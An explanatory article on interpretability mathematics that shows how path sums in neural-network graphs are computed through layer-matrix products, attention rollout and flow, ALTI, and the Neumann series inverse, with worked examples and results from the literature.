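# Summing influence over all paths in a neural network with matrix products and Neumann series

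## Graphs, paths and why they cannot be listed one by one

A neural network computes its output in steps, each using results from earlier steps. To study how it arrives at an output, researchers often draw it as a graph, with a node for each component and an arrow wherever one component feeds directly into another. An early node affects a late one along many paths, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the network's depth. Summing over paths means adding up the effects along all of them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what trained networks compute internally, use these sums to rank the parts of a language model by how much they contribute to a particular output.

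### Edges, weights and path strength

A directed graph consists of nodes and edges, where each edge leads from a source node to a target node. A path is a sequence of edges that leads from one node to another, following the direction of each edge. The graph is acyclic if no path returns to the node where it began. Any network that runs once from input to output has an acyclic graph, because later results cannot feed earlier ones. Its nodes can therefore be ordered so that every edge points forward.

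Each edge has a weight, a number for how strongly the source directly affects the target. The strength of a path is the product of the weights along it, which is the right calculation when the weights are rates. If an extra unit at node 1 adds 2 units at node 2, and an extra unit at node 2 adds 3 at node 3, then an extra unit at node 1 adds 6 units at node 3 through node 2. A direct edge of weight 4 from node 1 to node 3 would bring the total to 10. This is the chain rule of calculus, and Edelman, Akyürek and Wang (2023) use it in *Backpropagation through Back Substitution with a Backslash* to describe differentiating computer programs as a problem about weighted graphs. There, edge weights are the derivatives of single steps, and path weights give the derivatives of later results with respect to earlier ones.

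The adjacency matrix of a graph is the table of its edge weights. If rows are targets and columns are sources, the entry in row t and column s is the weight of the edge from s to t, or zero if there is no such edge. Edelman and colleagues put the sources in the rows instead, and transposing the matrix converts one form into the other. If the nodes of an acyclic graph are listed in order of computation, all the nonzero entries of the target-by-source matrix lie below the diagonal.

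### A transformer as a graph

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation in terms of a residual stream, a vector at each token position that starts as the embedding. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head takes a weighted average over the current and earlier positions and transforms it linearly. The weights, called the attention pattern, depend on the text. An MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network with a nonlinear step in the middle, then processes each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into logits, one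 score for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

Because the stream is a plain sum, the output of every component reaches every later component directly. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) counts the edges in a small model with two attention blocks. The first attention block has one incoming edge, from the embedding, the first MLP has two, and so on up to five for the final linear layer, which makes 15 edges among six nodes. Even this small graph has 16 different paths from the embedding to the output.

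Elhage and colleagues explained transformers in terms of such paths. A transformer without MLPs, with its attention patterns held fixed, is a product of matrices, one factor per layer. Expanding the product gives a sum with one term for each end-to-end path. For a single layer, the terms are the direct path from embedding to logits and one path through each head. Two layers of h heads give (1 + h)² terms. They analyzed models of at most two layers, where a person can still examine each term. Twelve layers of twelve heads would give 13¹² terms, or about 2.3 × 10¹³.

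### Features and attribution graphs

Heads and MLPs are also coarse nodes, since a single one takes part in many unrelated tasks, so recent work uses smaller nodes such as features. A feature is a learned direction in a model's activations (the intermediate vectors it computes) that is active on few inputs and often has a recognisable meaning. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes a feature in the small language model GPT-2 that responds most strongly to pieces of European surnames, chiefly Polish ones. This feature comes from a transcoder, a sparse network trained to reproduce the output of an MLP layer from its input. An error node represents the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder fails to reproduce. An attribution graph for one prompt has token embeddings, active features, error terms and output logits as its nodes,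 and the direct linear effects between them as its edges.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) defines the weight of an edge, called the direct attribution, as the source's activation times a linear weight from source to target. For two features at the same token position, Dunefsky and colleagues compute the linear weight as the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. The decoder vector is what the earlier feature adds to the residual stream per unit of activation, and the encoder vector determines how strongly the later feature reacts to the stream. The dot product measures how well the two vectors line up. In this case, only the activation depends on the prompt. When attention heads come in between, the linear weight also depends on the prompt, through the attention pattern.

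"Direct" here means that the effect passes through no other feature, though it may still take several routes through the rest of the model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a first-layer feature that affects a logit partly through the residual stream alone and possibly also through an attention head. The linear weight that Ameisen and colleagues use is the sum over all such routes. In their graphs, a feature's incoming edges add up to its total input, which determines whether and how strongly the feature becomes active.

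Walker and Ewetz (2025) use the term "attribution graph" in a second sense in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*. The nodes of their graph are the tokens of a prompt and of the model's answer, and an edge runs from each token to the later answer tokens it influenced. They also add up influence along paths, to trace a late part of an answer back to the prompt through the model's intermediate reasoning, but they do not present the edges as a description of the model's internal computation.

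### How fast the paths multiply

Suppose a graph has n nodes in each layer and an edge from every node to every node in the next layer. A path of L steps between a given first node and a given last node passes through L − 1 layers in between and can use any of the n nodes in each, so there are n^(L−1) such paths. With 100 tokens as the nodes in each layer and 12 steps, there are 100¹¹, or 10²², paths. A computer that went through a billion paths a second would need about 300,000 years.

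Language models allow fewer paths than this, because a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. With 100 tokens and 12 steps, there are about 4 × 10¹⁴ paths from the first token to the last, which a fast machine could list in days. Doubling the depth to 24 steps raises this to about 4 × 10²⁴.

The number of paths grows even faster with the number of nodes when every earlier node connects to every later one. A path from the first node to the last can visit any subset of the N − 2 nodes in between, in a fixed order, so there are 2^(N−2) paths. Edelman and colleagues write out the case of four nodes, where the paths are 1→4, 1→2→4, 1→3→4 and 1→2→3→4. With 55 nodes, there are about 9 × 10¹⁵ paths.

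This kind of growth first drew attention in image classifiers. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) observed that data can either enter or skip each block of a residual network, so each added block doubles the number of paths and n blocks give 2ⁿ. Their network of 54 blocks had about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ paths. When they deleted ten blocks at random, only about one path in a thousand remained, but the error rate stayed around 0.2, so the network did not depend on a few particular paths.

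Veit and colleagues also measured how much gradient, the signal that drives training, flows along paths of each length. The gradient on a single path shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks it went through. More than 95% of the paths went through between 19 and 35 blocks, but paths through more than about 20 contributed almost nothing. Most of the gradient came from shorter, much rarer paths. They calculated the total for each length by multiplying the number of paths by the typical size of the gradient on one of them. This ignores that gradients on different paths may point in opposite directions and cancel, so the totals show which path lengths make large contributions but not the net gradient.

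When the nodes are features, a graph has far too many paths to list. Ameisen and colleagues report on the order of a hundred active features per token position, and graphs that can have millions of edges even for short prompts. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the approach to diffusion models (networks that generate data by removing noise step by step), uses smaller graphs, typically with a thousand nodes and about 10⁵ edges. That is about a fifth of the pairs of nodes that an edge could join. If the edges were placed at random among those pairs, the expected number of paths from the first node to the last would be roughly 10⁷⁸.

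One response is to list only the strongest paths. The algorithm of Dunefsky and colleagues starts from a chosen feature and works backwards. In each round, it extends every path it has kept by one earlier component, then keeps a fixed number of the extended paths with the highest attributions. After the last round, it merges the remaining paths into a graph, in which a node's attribution is the sum over the distinct paths that begin there. This finds the main paths quickly, and a person can read the result. But a thousand weak paths may together outweigh one strong path, and the search misses their combined influence if it drops each one individually. Dunefsky and colleagues suggest adding error nodes to account for the omitted paths.

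The exact total can still be computed, because the paths share their edges. The layered graph with 10²² paths between two nodes has only 120,000 edges, and the graph of 55 fully connected nodes has 1,485. The values on these edges determine the whole sum, and a calculation that reuses partial results can find it without listing each path. The simplest case is paths of two edges. *SCAN* (2026), a method for editing the knowledge stored in language models, multiplies the attribution from u to an intermediate node w by the attribution from w to v, and adds up these products over every w.

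### A five-node example

A small attribution graph shows what we can and cannot learn from such a sum. It has an embedding E, an error node R, two features A and B, and an output logit T. The table gives the direct attributions, with targets in the rows and sources in the columns.

| Target | E | R | A | B | T | Total input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
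| A | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| T | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 |

E and R have no incoming edges. The network has no biases (constants added to a node's input), and features A and B are both above their activation thresholds, so each feature's activation equals its total input, which is 4 for A and 3 for B. The logit T is 10. A excites T directly but also lowers it indirectly by inhibiting B, which excites T.

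Three paths lead from E to T. Multiplying the direct attributions along each path gives 12, 30 and −36, which sum to 6. This sum does not measure E's influence on T, because the products count activation twice. For example, the attribution of 4 from A to T already includes the full activation of A, including the part that came from R, so it should not be multiplied by the attribution of 3 from E to A. The correct method is to divide every attribution after the first by the activation of its source, which recovers the linear weight. The weights are 4/4 = 1 from A to T, 6/3 = 2 from B to T, and −2/4 = −0.5 from A to B.

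| Path | Direct attributions multiplied | First attribution times later weights |
|---|---|---|
| E→A→T | 3 × 4 = 12 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| E→B→T | 5 × 6 = 30 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| E→A→B→T | 3 × (−2) × 6 = −36 | 3 × (−0.5) × 2 = −3 |
| Sum | 6 | 10 |

The second sum measures the part of T that comes from E. Here it equals T, since the two paths from R contribute 1 and −1, which cancel. The path attributions of Dunefsky and colleagues also take this second form. They count the activation of the earliest node once and use only weights after it.

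In general, then, the quantity to compute for a source s and a target t is

total(s, t) = Σ over all paths from s to t of (the product of the edge weights along the path).

The formula gives a number for any acyclic graph and any weights, but the number describes the network only under two conditions. Multiplying the weights along a path must give the influence along that path, as the example shows. Each node must also respond linearly to its inputs, so that the effects of separate paths add.

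Most parts of a real network are nonlinear. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, expand a residual network into terms involving one block, two blocks and so on, and the number of terms again grows as 2ⁿ for n blocks. In a two-block term, the later block appears only through its derivative at the original input, so the "weight" of that step depends on the input. Higher-order terms also contain second and higher derivatives, which describe, among other things, the joint effect of two earlier blocks on a third. Such an effect cannot be assigned to a single path.

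## Multiplying layer matrices: attention rollout and its successors

When every edge in a graph leads from one layer to the next, multiplying one matrix per layer adds up the strengths of all paths. Since 2020, researchers have used this method to trace a transformer's output back to its input tokens, with attention weights as the edge weights. Later work has mostly tried to find better edge weights.

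### Why the product contains every path

Let W₁ be the matrix of weights from layer 0 to layer 1, again with targets in the rows, and let W₂ be the matrix from layer 1 to layer 2. If layer 1 has three nodes, the entry of W₂W₁ for source s and target t is

(W₂W₁)(t, s) = W₂(t, 1)·W₁(1, s) + W₂(t, 2)·W₁(2, s) + W₂(t, 3)·W₁(3, s).

Each term is the strength of one two-step path from s to t, and there is one term for each intermediate node. The entry is therefore the total strength of all these paths.

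Further layers work the same way. Suppose a matrix P holds the path sums from layer 0 to some later layer, and W holds the weights from that layer to the next. Every path from a node s in layer 0 to a node t in the next layer passes through exactly one node m in the layer before t. All the paths through m end with the edge from m to t, so their sum is W(t, m)P(m, s). Adding these sums over every m gives the (t, s) entry of WP. For L layers, the full product is W_L⋯W₂W₁, with the latest layer on the left.

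Using each shared edge once for a whole group of paths greatly reduces the number of multiplications. Multiplying two n × n matrices in the standard way takes n³ multiplications. The graph with 100 nodes per layer and 12 steps has 10²² paths between any two end nodes, and summing them for every such pair takes 11 matrix products, or 11 million multiplications. For a single target, multiplying its row of W_L by each earlier matrix in turn is enough, which takes n² multiplications per product, or 110,000 in total.

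Multiplying one matrix per layer can account for residual connections, because each one is treated as an edge from a token to itself in the next layer. A graph with edges that skip layers needs a single matrix covering all its nodes.

### Attention rollout

In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) applied layer products to attention. A head's attention matrix has one row of non-negative weights per token, and each row sums to 1. Researchers often displayed these weights to explain a prediction. In higher layers, however, each position already holds a mixture of many tokens, so a large weight on a position does not single out the word originally at that position.

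Attention rollout traces attention weights back to the input. For each layer, Abnar and Zuidema average the attention matrices of all heads into one matrix A, then replace A with ½A + ½I. The identity matrix I represents the residual connection, and the factors of ½ keep each row's sum at 1. The rollout is the product of these matrices over the layers. If each weight is the proportion of information that one node passes to another, each entry of the rollout is the total share of the information at a position in a later layer that comes from a given input token.

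A case with two tokens and two layers shows the calculation.

| Layer | Attention rows | Rows after mixing with the identity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.4) | (1, 0) and (0.3, 0.7) |
| 2 | (1, 0) and (0.2, 0.8) | (1, 0) and (0.1, 0.9) |

Two paths lead from token 1 at the input to token 2 after layer 2. The path that moves to token 2's position in layer 1 has strength 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the path that moves there in layer 2 has strength 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Only one path leads from token 2 to itself, with strength 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Summing over paths gives token 2 a share of 0.37 from token 1 and 0.63 from itself. The attention weights of layer 2 alone would give 0.2 and 0.8, and multiplying the attention matrices without the identity would give 0.68 and 0.32.

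To test the method, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word token, measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and compared the resulting ranking of the words with the ranking by attention. For the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 with raw attention and 0.71 with rollout. Rollout had little advantage in DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, after fine-tuning for sentiment classification. For that test, the reference was input gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word's embedding. The correlation was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

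### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the same weights as edge capacities. A path can carry only as much as the smallest weight along it, so that weight is its strength, instead of the product of the weights. Paths that share an edge must also share its capacity, so adding up the strengths of all paths would overcount. A maximum-flow algorithm finds the largest total flow possible without exceeding any edge's capacity.

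In the two-token case, the flow between token 1 at the input and token 2 at the output is 0.4, with 0.1 passing through token 1's position in layer 1 and 0.3 through token 2's. The flow from token 2 to itself is 0.7. The two flows add up to 1.1 because the algorithm computes each one separately, so they are not shares of a whole.

On the verb task, attention flow scored about the same as rollout when compared with word replacement (0.70 against 0.71 in the last layer) and higher when compared with input gradients (0.61 against 0.54). Abnar and Zuidema considered flow more reliable. They thought that following the proportions strictly does not make the results more accurate, since the method already relies on many simplifying assumptions.

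However, flow takes much more computation than rollout. For d layers and n tokens, "Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" gives the number of operations as O(d·n²) for rollout and O(d²·n⁴) for flow, where O means that the number grows at most in proportion to the expression. The rollout figure is correct for a single target, which needs only one row of the matrix. Computing the full matrix takes O(d·n³) operations with standard multiplication. For 12 layers and 100 tokens, the expressions equal 120,000 for one row of the rollout, 12 million for the full rollout and 14.4 billion for flow.

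### What attention weights leave out

Rollout treats an attention weight as a measure of contribution, but what a head adds to the residual stream also depends on the source's value vector (the content the head reads from the source) and the output projection (the matrix that writes this content into the stream). A token with a large attention weight can contribute almost nothing if its value vector is short. Rollout also sets the residual share to one half, however much a layer changes the stream. It leaves out MLPs and normalization, and takes the attention patterns as given.

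The rollout calculation also does not depend on which output is being explained, so an image classifier's rollout is the same for "cat" as for "dog". *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, notes that rollout has an empirical motivation but no theoretical justification, and describes variants that use gradients to make the scores specific to a class. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) objects that attention-based methods reveal only internal routing and do not measure a token's influence on the prediction.

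### Replacing attention weights with measured contributions

*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) also multiplies layer matrices but computes them differently. Its method, ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), splits the output of an attention block at each position into a sum of vectors, one per source token, plus constants. Each vector includes the attention weights of all heads, the value and output projections, and the normalization. The vector for the position's own token also includes the residual connection, so ALTI needs no fixed residual share.

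ALTI scores each vector by how close it is to the block's full output. It takes the L1 norm of the output, subtracts the L1 distance between the output and the vector (the sum of the absolute differences between their components), and sets negative scores to zero. It then divides each score by the total for the position, which gives a row that sums to 1.

Suppose the output is (3, 1), which has length 4, and two tokens contribute (2, 1) and (1, 0). Their distances from the output are 1 and 3. Subtracting these from 4 gives scores of 3 and 1, so their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. If the contributions were (4, 2) and (−1, −1) instead, the distances would be 2 and 6, and the second token would receive a share of 0 even though it lowers both components of the output. ALTI can therefore miss tokens whose contributions oppose those of the other tokens.

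Ferrando and colleagues tested the method by deleting words from the input. Comprehensiveness is the average drop in the probability of the predicted class after removing the highest-ranked words (higher is better). Sufficiency is the average drop when only those words remain (lower is better). The table gives results for the language model BERT on two sets of film reviews, SST-2, which has short sentences, and IMDB, which has longer texts. Integrated gradients, one of the methods compared, averages the gradient along a straight line from a blank input to the real one.

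| Method | SST-2 comprehensiveness | SST-2 sufficiency | IMDB comprehensiveness | IMDB sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.074 | 0.270 | 0.090 | 0.185 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.084 | 0.214 | 0.060 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.308 | 0.031 |

ALTI also gave more consistent rankings than the gradient methods across ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. Another experiment compared two ways of measuring contributions, both followed by the same matrix product. Comprehensiveness on SST-2 was 0.134 when each vector's contribution was its length and 0.300 when it was its distance from the output, so the choice of edge weights alone made a large difference. ALTI still leaves out the MLPs and the final classifier, so it gives the same explanation for every class.

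### Why long products lose information

Both rollout and ALTI multiply matrices whose rows are non-negative and sum to 1. Multiplying by each new layer's matrix therefore replaces the rows of the earlier layers' product with weighted averages of those rows. Repeated averaging tends to make the rows more alike. Once they are nearly identical, the product still ranks the input tokens, but in the same order for every target.

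This can happen quickly. If the first mixed matrix from the two-token case is repeated, token 2's share in its own row is multiplied by 0.7 at each layer, and none of the lost share comes back through token 1. After 24 layers the share is 0.7²⁴, or about 0.0002, so both rows are practically (1, 0).

The Dobrushin coefficient, κ, measures how different the rows of a matrix are. It is half the largest sum of absolute differences between the entries of any two rows. It is 1 if two rows have no overlap and 0 if all rows are the same. For the matrix in the example, κ is 0.7. The coefficient of a product of matrices is at most the product of their coefficients.

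Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, applied this theory to rollout in July 2026. They prove that a rollout matrix with a small κ is close to a matrix in which every row is the average row. For any target, the absolute differences from the average row add up to less than 2κ. They also prove limits for a single layer with n tokens:

(n − 2) / (2(n − 1)) ≤ κ(½A + ½I) ≤ ½(1 + κ(A)).

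The lower limit approaches one half as n grows, since half of each mixed matrix is the identity. The upper limit is below 1 for ordinary attention, but this does not prove that κ falls to zero with depth, because κ(A) could approach 1 in later layers.

They trained transformers with 3 to 20 layers to predict people's ages from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements, using one token per measurement. The κ of the rollout averaged over the test data fell from 0.17 with 3 layers to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ with 20. It nearly halved with each additional layer, which is what the fixed residual share would produce if all the rows of every attention matrix were identical. But accuracy hardly changed with depth, so the deeper models were not losing the information they needed. The six measurements that rollout ranked highest overlapped by 50–78% on average with the top six from a gradient-based method, but over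 all 72 measurements the two rankings were almost uncorrelated.

Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, worked out when the upper limit for a layer is exact. In at least one of the pairs of tokens whose attention rows differ most, each token must attend to itself at least as strongly as the other attends to it. Two tokens that attend only to each other don't meet this condition. Their attention rows, (0, 1) and (1, 0), are as different as possible, but averaging with the identity matrix turns both into (½, ½).

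Rola tested DINOv2 image models, considering only the tokens that represent image patches. The condition held in 24,566 of 24,576 combinations of image and layer, but multiplying the layer limits still gave a poor estimate of κ for the full rollout. For the largest model, with 24 layers, the average limit was 0.065, while κ for the average rollout was 0.0022. If rollout described the whole network, nearly every patch would end up with the same representation. Yet DINOv2's patch features work well for tasks that require telling patches apart, such as outlining objects and estimating depth. Rola concludes that the parts of the network that rollout omits or simplifies must keep the patches distinct.

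### Flat maps in image models

A small κ means that the rows are alike, but they need not be uniform. Biccari and colleagues point out that κ is zero both when every row spreads its weight equally and when every row puts all its weight on the same token. In image models, where any patch can attend to any other, the rows are often nearly uniform. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) reports that rollout on the image model ViT-B/16 is very stable but produces almost uniform maps that do not locate anything. For MAE, another image model, *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing* (2026) reports an average variance of about 10⁻⁶ across the scores of 196 patches. Since the scores sum to 1, a typical patch's score differs from the mean by only about a fifth of the mean.

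Small differences can still rank the patches usefully. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), rollout over all 12 layers had a deletion score of 0.211 on one dataset, against 0.367 for the last layer's attention alone. A low score means the model's confidence falls quickly when the highest-ranked parts of the image are removed. Rollout also beat last-layer attention on a second dataset, MVTec, but RISE, which masks random parts of an image and observes the output, beat both.

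*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) also found that three other methods beat rollout. It compared the effect of removing the lowest-ranked patches first with that of removing the highest-ranked first. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.27 and the others scored between 0.34 and 0.38. On a two-class version of the VOC dataset, rollout scored 0.15 and the others scored between 0.40 and 0.46. Rollout remains in use because it is simple and covers every layer. For example, *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) used it to measure a vision transformer's attention while fine-tuning the model towards human attention patterns.

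### Language models and the residual share

Tokens in a language model that generates text cannot attend to later ones, so information can spread from the first token to all later positions but not back. Abnar and Zuidema, whose own models had no such restriction, warned that rollout would favour early tokens in such models. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that without residual connections, and with suitable bounds on the model's weights, the first token's share approaches 1 exponentially as layers are added.

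Residual connections slow this down, but only slightly in a deep model if their share is one half. The path that stays in the residual stream through 24 layers then has a strength of 0.5²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives an exact formula for each position's influence at any fixed residual share, assuming that each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, as it roughly does before training. The first tokens gain influence from the many paths that start from them, and the last token gains it from the residual stream, so tokens in the middle have the least. The predicted influence by position had a rank correlation of 0.99 with gradients in an untrained 24-layer version of the language model Qwen2.

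For trained models, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, measured the shares instead of fixing them. If the stream has length a before an attention layer and length b after it, and the layer adds a vector of length c, the attention share is

λ = (b + c − a) / (2b).

For example, if a stream of length 10 gains a vector of length 1 in the same direction, λ is 2/22, or 1/11, which is exactly the fraction of the new stream that came from attention. The mixed matrix is then (1 − λ)I + λA. Lowering λ makes a large difference over many layers. With λ = 0.1 in the two-token example, token 2 keeps 0.94 of its own share per layer and about 0.23 after 24 layers, compared with 0.0002 after 24 layers when λ is one half.

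Herasimchyk and colleagues tested three versions of rollout against gradients in ten language models, using three collections of text. They measured how far, on average, influence would have to move along the text to turn rollout's distribution over positions into the gradient-based one, as a fraction of the text's length. The mean distance was 0.62 when rollout left out residual connections, 0.60 when it gave them a fixed share of one half, and 0.09 when it used their measured shares. The results were similar (0.64, 0.63 and 0.10) on one of the collections when the reference was the effect of blanking out each token.

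They also proved that, with bounded weights, later tokens retain some influence at unlimited depth if the sum of the attention shares over all layers is finite. If the sum grows without limit, as it does for any fixed share above zero, the first token ends up with all the influence.

These tests concern the average influence of each position over many texts. For five of the ten models, Herasimchyk and colleagues removed the content of the text from the attention matrices, leaving only the effect of position. The close match shows that measured shares correct rollout's bias towards early tokens, but not that rollout can identify which words mattered in a particular prompt.

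## Matrix powers, the Neumann series and the inverse

A product of one matrix per layer covers only paths that take exactly one step in each layer. Many edges in an attribution graph skip layers. For example, an early feature can affect a logit directly. To include paths that use these edges, we can put the weights of all edges into a single adjacency matrix A and sum its powers. In an acyclic graph this sum has finitely many terms, and we can compute it exactly by inverting one matrix.

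### What the powers contain

Entry (t, s) of A^k is the total strength of all k-step paths from s to t. The proof is by induction on k and uses the same step as for layer products, except that the second-to-last node m can now be any node in the graph. For k = 1, the only possible one-step path from s to t is the edge between them, and A(t, s) is its weight, or zero if there is no edge. Now suppose the statement holds for some k. By the rule for multiplying matrices,

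A^(k+1)(t, s) = Σ over all nodes m of A(t, m) · A^k(m, s).

Each term extends the k-step paths from s to m by the edge from m to t. The sum includes every path of k + 1 steps exactly once, so the statement also holds for k + 1.

*The Transfer-matrix Method*, a section of Richard Stanley's textbook *Enumerative Combinatorics*, states the theorem for all directed graphs, with source nodes in the rows. If every edge has weight 1, every path has strength 1, so the entries of A^k count the k-step paths. By convention, A⁰ is the identity matrix I, which corresponds to one zero-step path from each node to itself.

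Let M be the matrix of the five-node example from the first section, since two of its features are already called A and B. The entries of M are the linear weights, with the activations of the embedding E and the error node R set to 1. The table lists every pair of nodes that a path connects.

| Source and target | M (one step) | M² (two steps) | M³ (three steps) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E to A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
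| R to A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E to B | 5 | −1.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| R to B | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| A to B | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| E to T | 0 | 13 | −3 | 10 |
| R to T | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| A to T | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| B to T | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The 13 from E to T is the sum of the strengths of the two-step paths, 3 through A and 10 through B. No path has four steps, so every entry of M⁴ is zero.

### Edges that skip layers

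Suppose E and R are in layer 0 of this graph, A in layer 1, B in layer 2 and T in layer 3. Of the three paths from E to T, only E→A→B→T moves up one layer at a time, and the other two each skip a layer. Multiplying the matrices for adjacent layers would therefore give −3, the entry of M³, instead of the total of 10 over all three paths.

The general case is easiest to see by splitting the adjacency matrix into blocks. In a network with three layers, the block W₁ holds the weights from layer 0 to layer 1, W₂ holds those from layer 1 to layer 2, and V holds those from layer 0 directly to layer 2.

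| Target | From layer 0 | From layer 1 | From layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1 | W₁ | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 2 | V | W₂ | 0 |

A² has a single nonzero block, W₂W₁, in the position where A has V. A + A² therefore has V + W₂W₁ in that position, which covers both the direct edges and the two-step paths. If no edges skip a layer, V is zero and this block is just W₂W₁.

Attention rollout avoids edges that skip layers by linking each token to itself in the next layer. The same method would work for a graph of features, but it would require a copy of each feature in every later layer up to the one containing its last target.

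### From the powers to an inverse

To add up the powers, multiply I + A + … + A^k by I − A:

(I − A)(I + A + … + A^k) = (I + A + … + A^k) − (A + A² + … + A^(k+1)) = I − A^(k+1).

All the powers in between cancel, as they do in the geometric series 1 + x + x² + … = 1/(1 − x). If A^(k+1) is zero, or approaches zero as k grows, the right-hand side becomes I. The sum of the powers, including I, is then the inverse of I − A, and subtracting I removes the paths of zero steps:

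A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

This is the Neumann series, named after the mathematician Carl Neumann, who used it in 1877 in potential theory.

If the nodes of an acyclic graph are listed in order of computation, A is strictly lower triangular (zero on and above the diagonal), and each step of a path leads to a node further down the list. A path in a graph of N nodes therefore has at most N − 1 steps, so A^N = 0. A matrix with a power equal to zero is called nilpotent.

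The powers usually reach zero much sooner, because Mᵏ is zero whenever k exceeds the number of steps in the longest path. The longest paths in the five-node example have three steps, so M⁴ = 0. The blog post *One Nonlinearity Left* describes a toy attribution graph with 306 active nodes from an eight-layer model. The eighth power was the first to equal zero, because a path could visit at most one node per layer and so had at most seven steps.

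This holds for weights of any size. The matrix I − A has ones on its diagonal and zeros above it, so its determinant is 1 and it always has an inverse. If every weight in the five-node example were a thousand times larger, M³ would be a billion times larger, but M⁴ would still be zero. The inverse gives the exact path sum, apart from rounding on a computer.

### SCAN's condition on the norm

*SCAN*, the method for editing a language model's knowledge, uses the same formula for what it calls the total attribution matrix. Its proposition requires that ‖A‖ < 1, where the norm ‖A‖ measures the size of the matrix A. One common norm is the largest sum of absolute values in any row.

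The proof uses this condition in two steps. First, the norm of A^k is at most ‖A‖^k, so the powers of A shrink to zero if ‖A‖ is below 1. Second, it follows that I − A has an inverse. If it had none, there would be a nonzero vector x with Ax = x. Applying A repeatedly would then leave x unchanged, which is impossible if the powers of A shrink to zero.

Both steps work for any graph whose matrix M has a norm below 1. They also work for an acyclic graph whatever the norm, because the powers of M eventually become exactly zero. In the five-node example, the row for B contains 5 and −0.5, so the largest absolute row sum is 5.5. This is far above 1, yet (I − M)⁻¹ − I equals the sums in the table.

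An appendix to *SCAN* notes that A is nilpotent and that its paths have limited length, and the algorithm sums powers of A instead of inverting a matrix. The appendix gives the pattern of zeros as a_ij = 0 for i ≥ j, which fits a matrix whose rows are sources, but the paper defines the rows as targets. A is nilpotent under either convention, because transposing a matrix does not change whether it is nilpotent.

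### Total effects in linear equation models

Social scientists summed over paths in structural equation models long before attribution graphs existed. In these models, each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus a random disturbance. Alwin and Hauser (1975), in *The Decomposition of Effects in Path Analysis*, explained how to interpret the models when the graph has no cycles. The direct effect of one variable on another is the weight of the edge between them. The total effect is how much the later variable changes after a given shift in the earlier one, through all paths combined.

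Suppose Xₐ affects X₁, X₂ and X₃, X₁ affects X₂ and X₃, and X₂ affects X₃. Let p₂₁ be the direct effect of X₁ on X₂, and so on. Substituting the equation for X₁ into the one for X₂ gives the total effect of Xₐ on X₂:

q₂ₐ = p₂ₐ + p₂₁p₁ₐ.

Substituting both equations into the one for X₃ gives

q₃ₐ = p₃ₐ + p₃₂p₂ₐ + p₃₁p₁ₐ + p₃₂p₂₁p₁ₐ.

The four terms are the strengths of the four paths from the first to the last node in a fully connected graph of four nodes.

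The same substitution for all variables at once leads to the inverse. Let x be the vector of all the variables and u the vector of what enters each one from outside the model. The equations are then x = Ax + u. Moving Ax to the left gives (I − A)x = u, so

x = (I − A)⁻¹u.

In a linear system, the path sum in entry (t, s) of the inverse is therefore the change in variable t when the outside input to variable s rises by one unit. In the five-node example, raising feature A by one unit would leave T unchanged, because the direct effect of 1 and the effect of −1 through B cancel.

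Alwin and Hauser considered multiplying and adding the weights by hand tedious and prone to mistakes, so they recommended a series of regressions instead. In a regression of X₃ on only the variables at the start of the graph, the coefficient of Xₐ is its total effect. Adding X₁ to the regression removes the part that passes through X₁, whether it then goes straight to X₃ or through X₂. Adding X₂ removes the remaining indirect part and leaves the direct effect.

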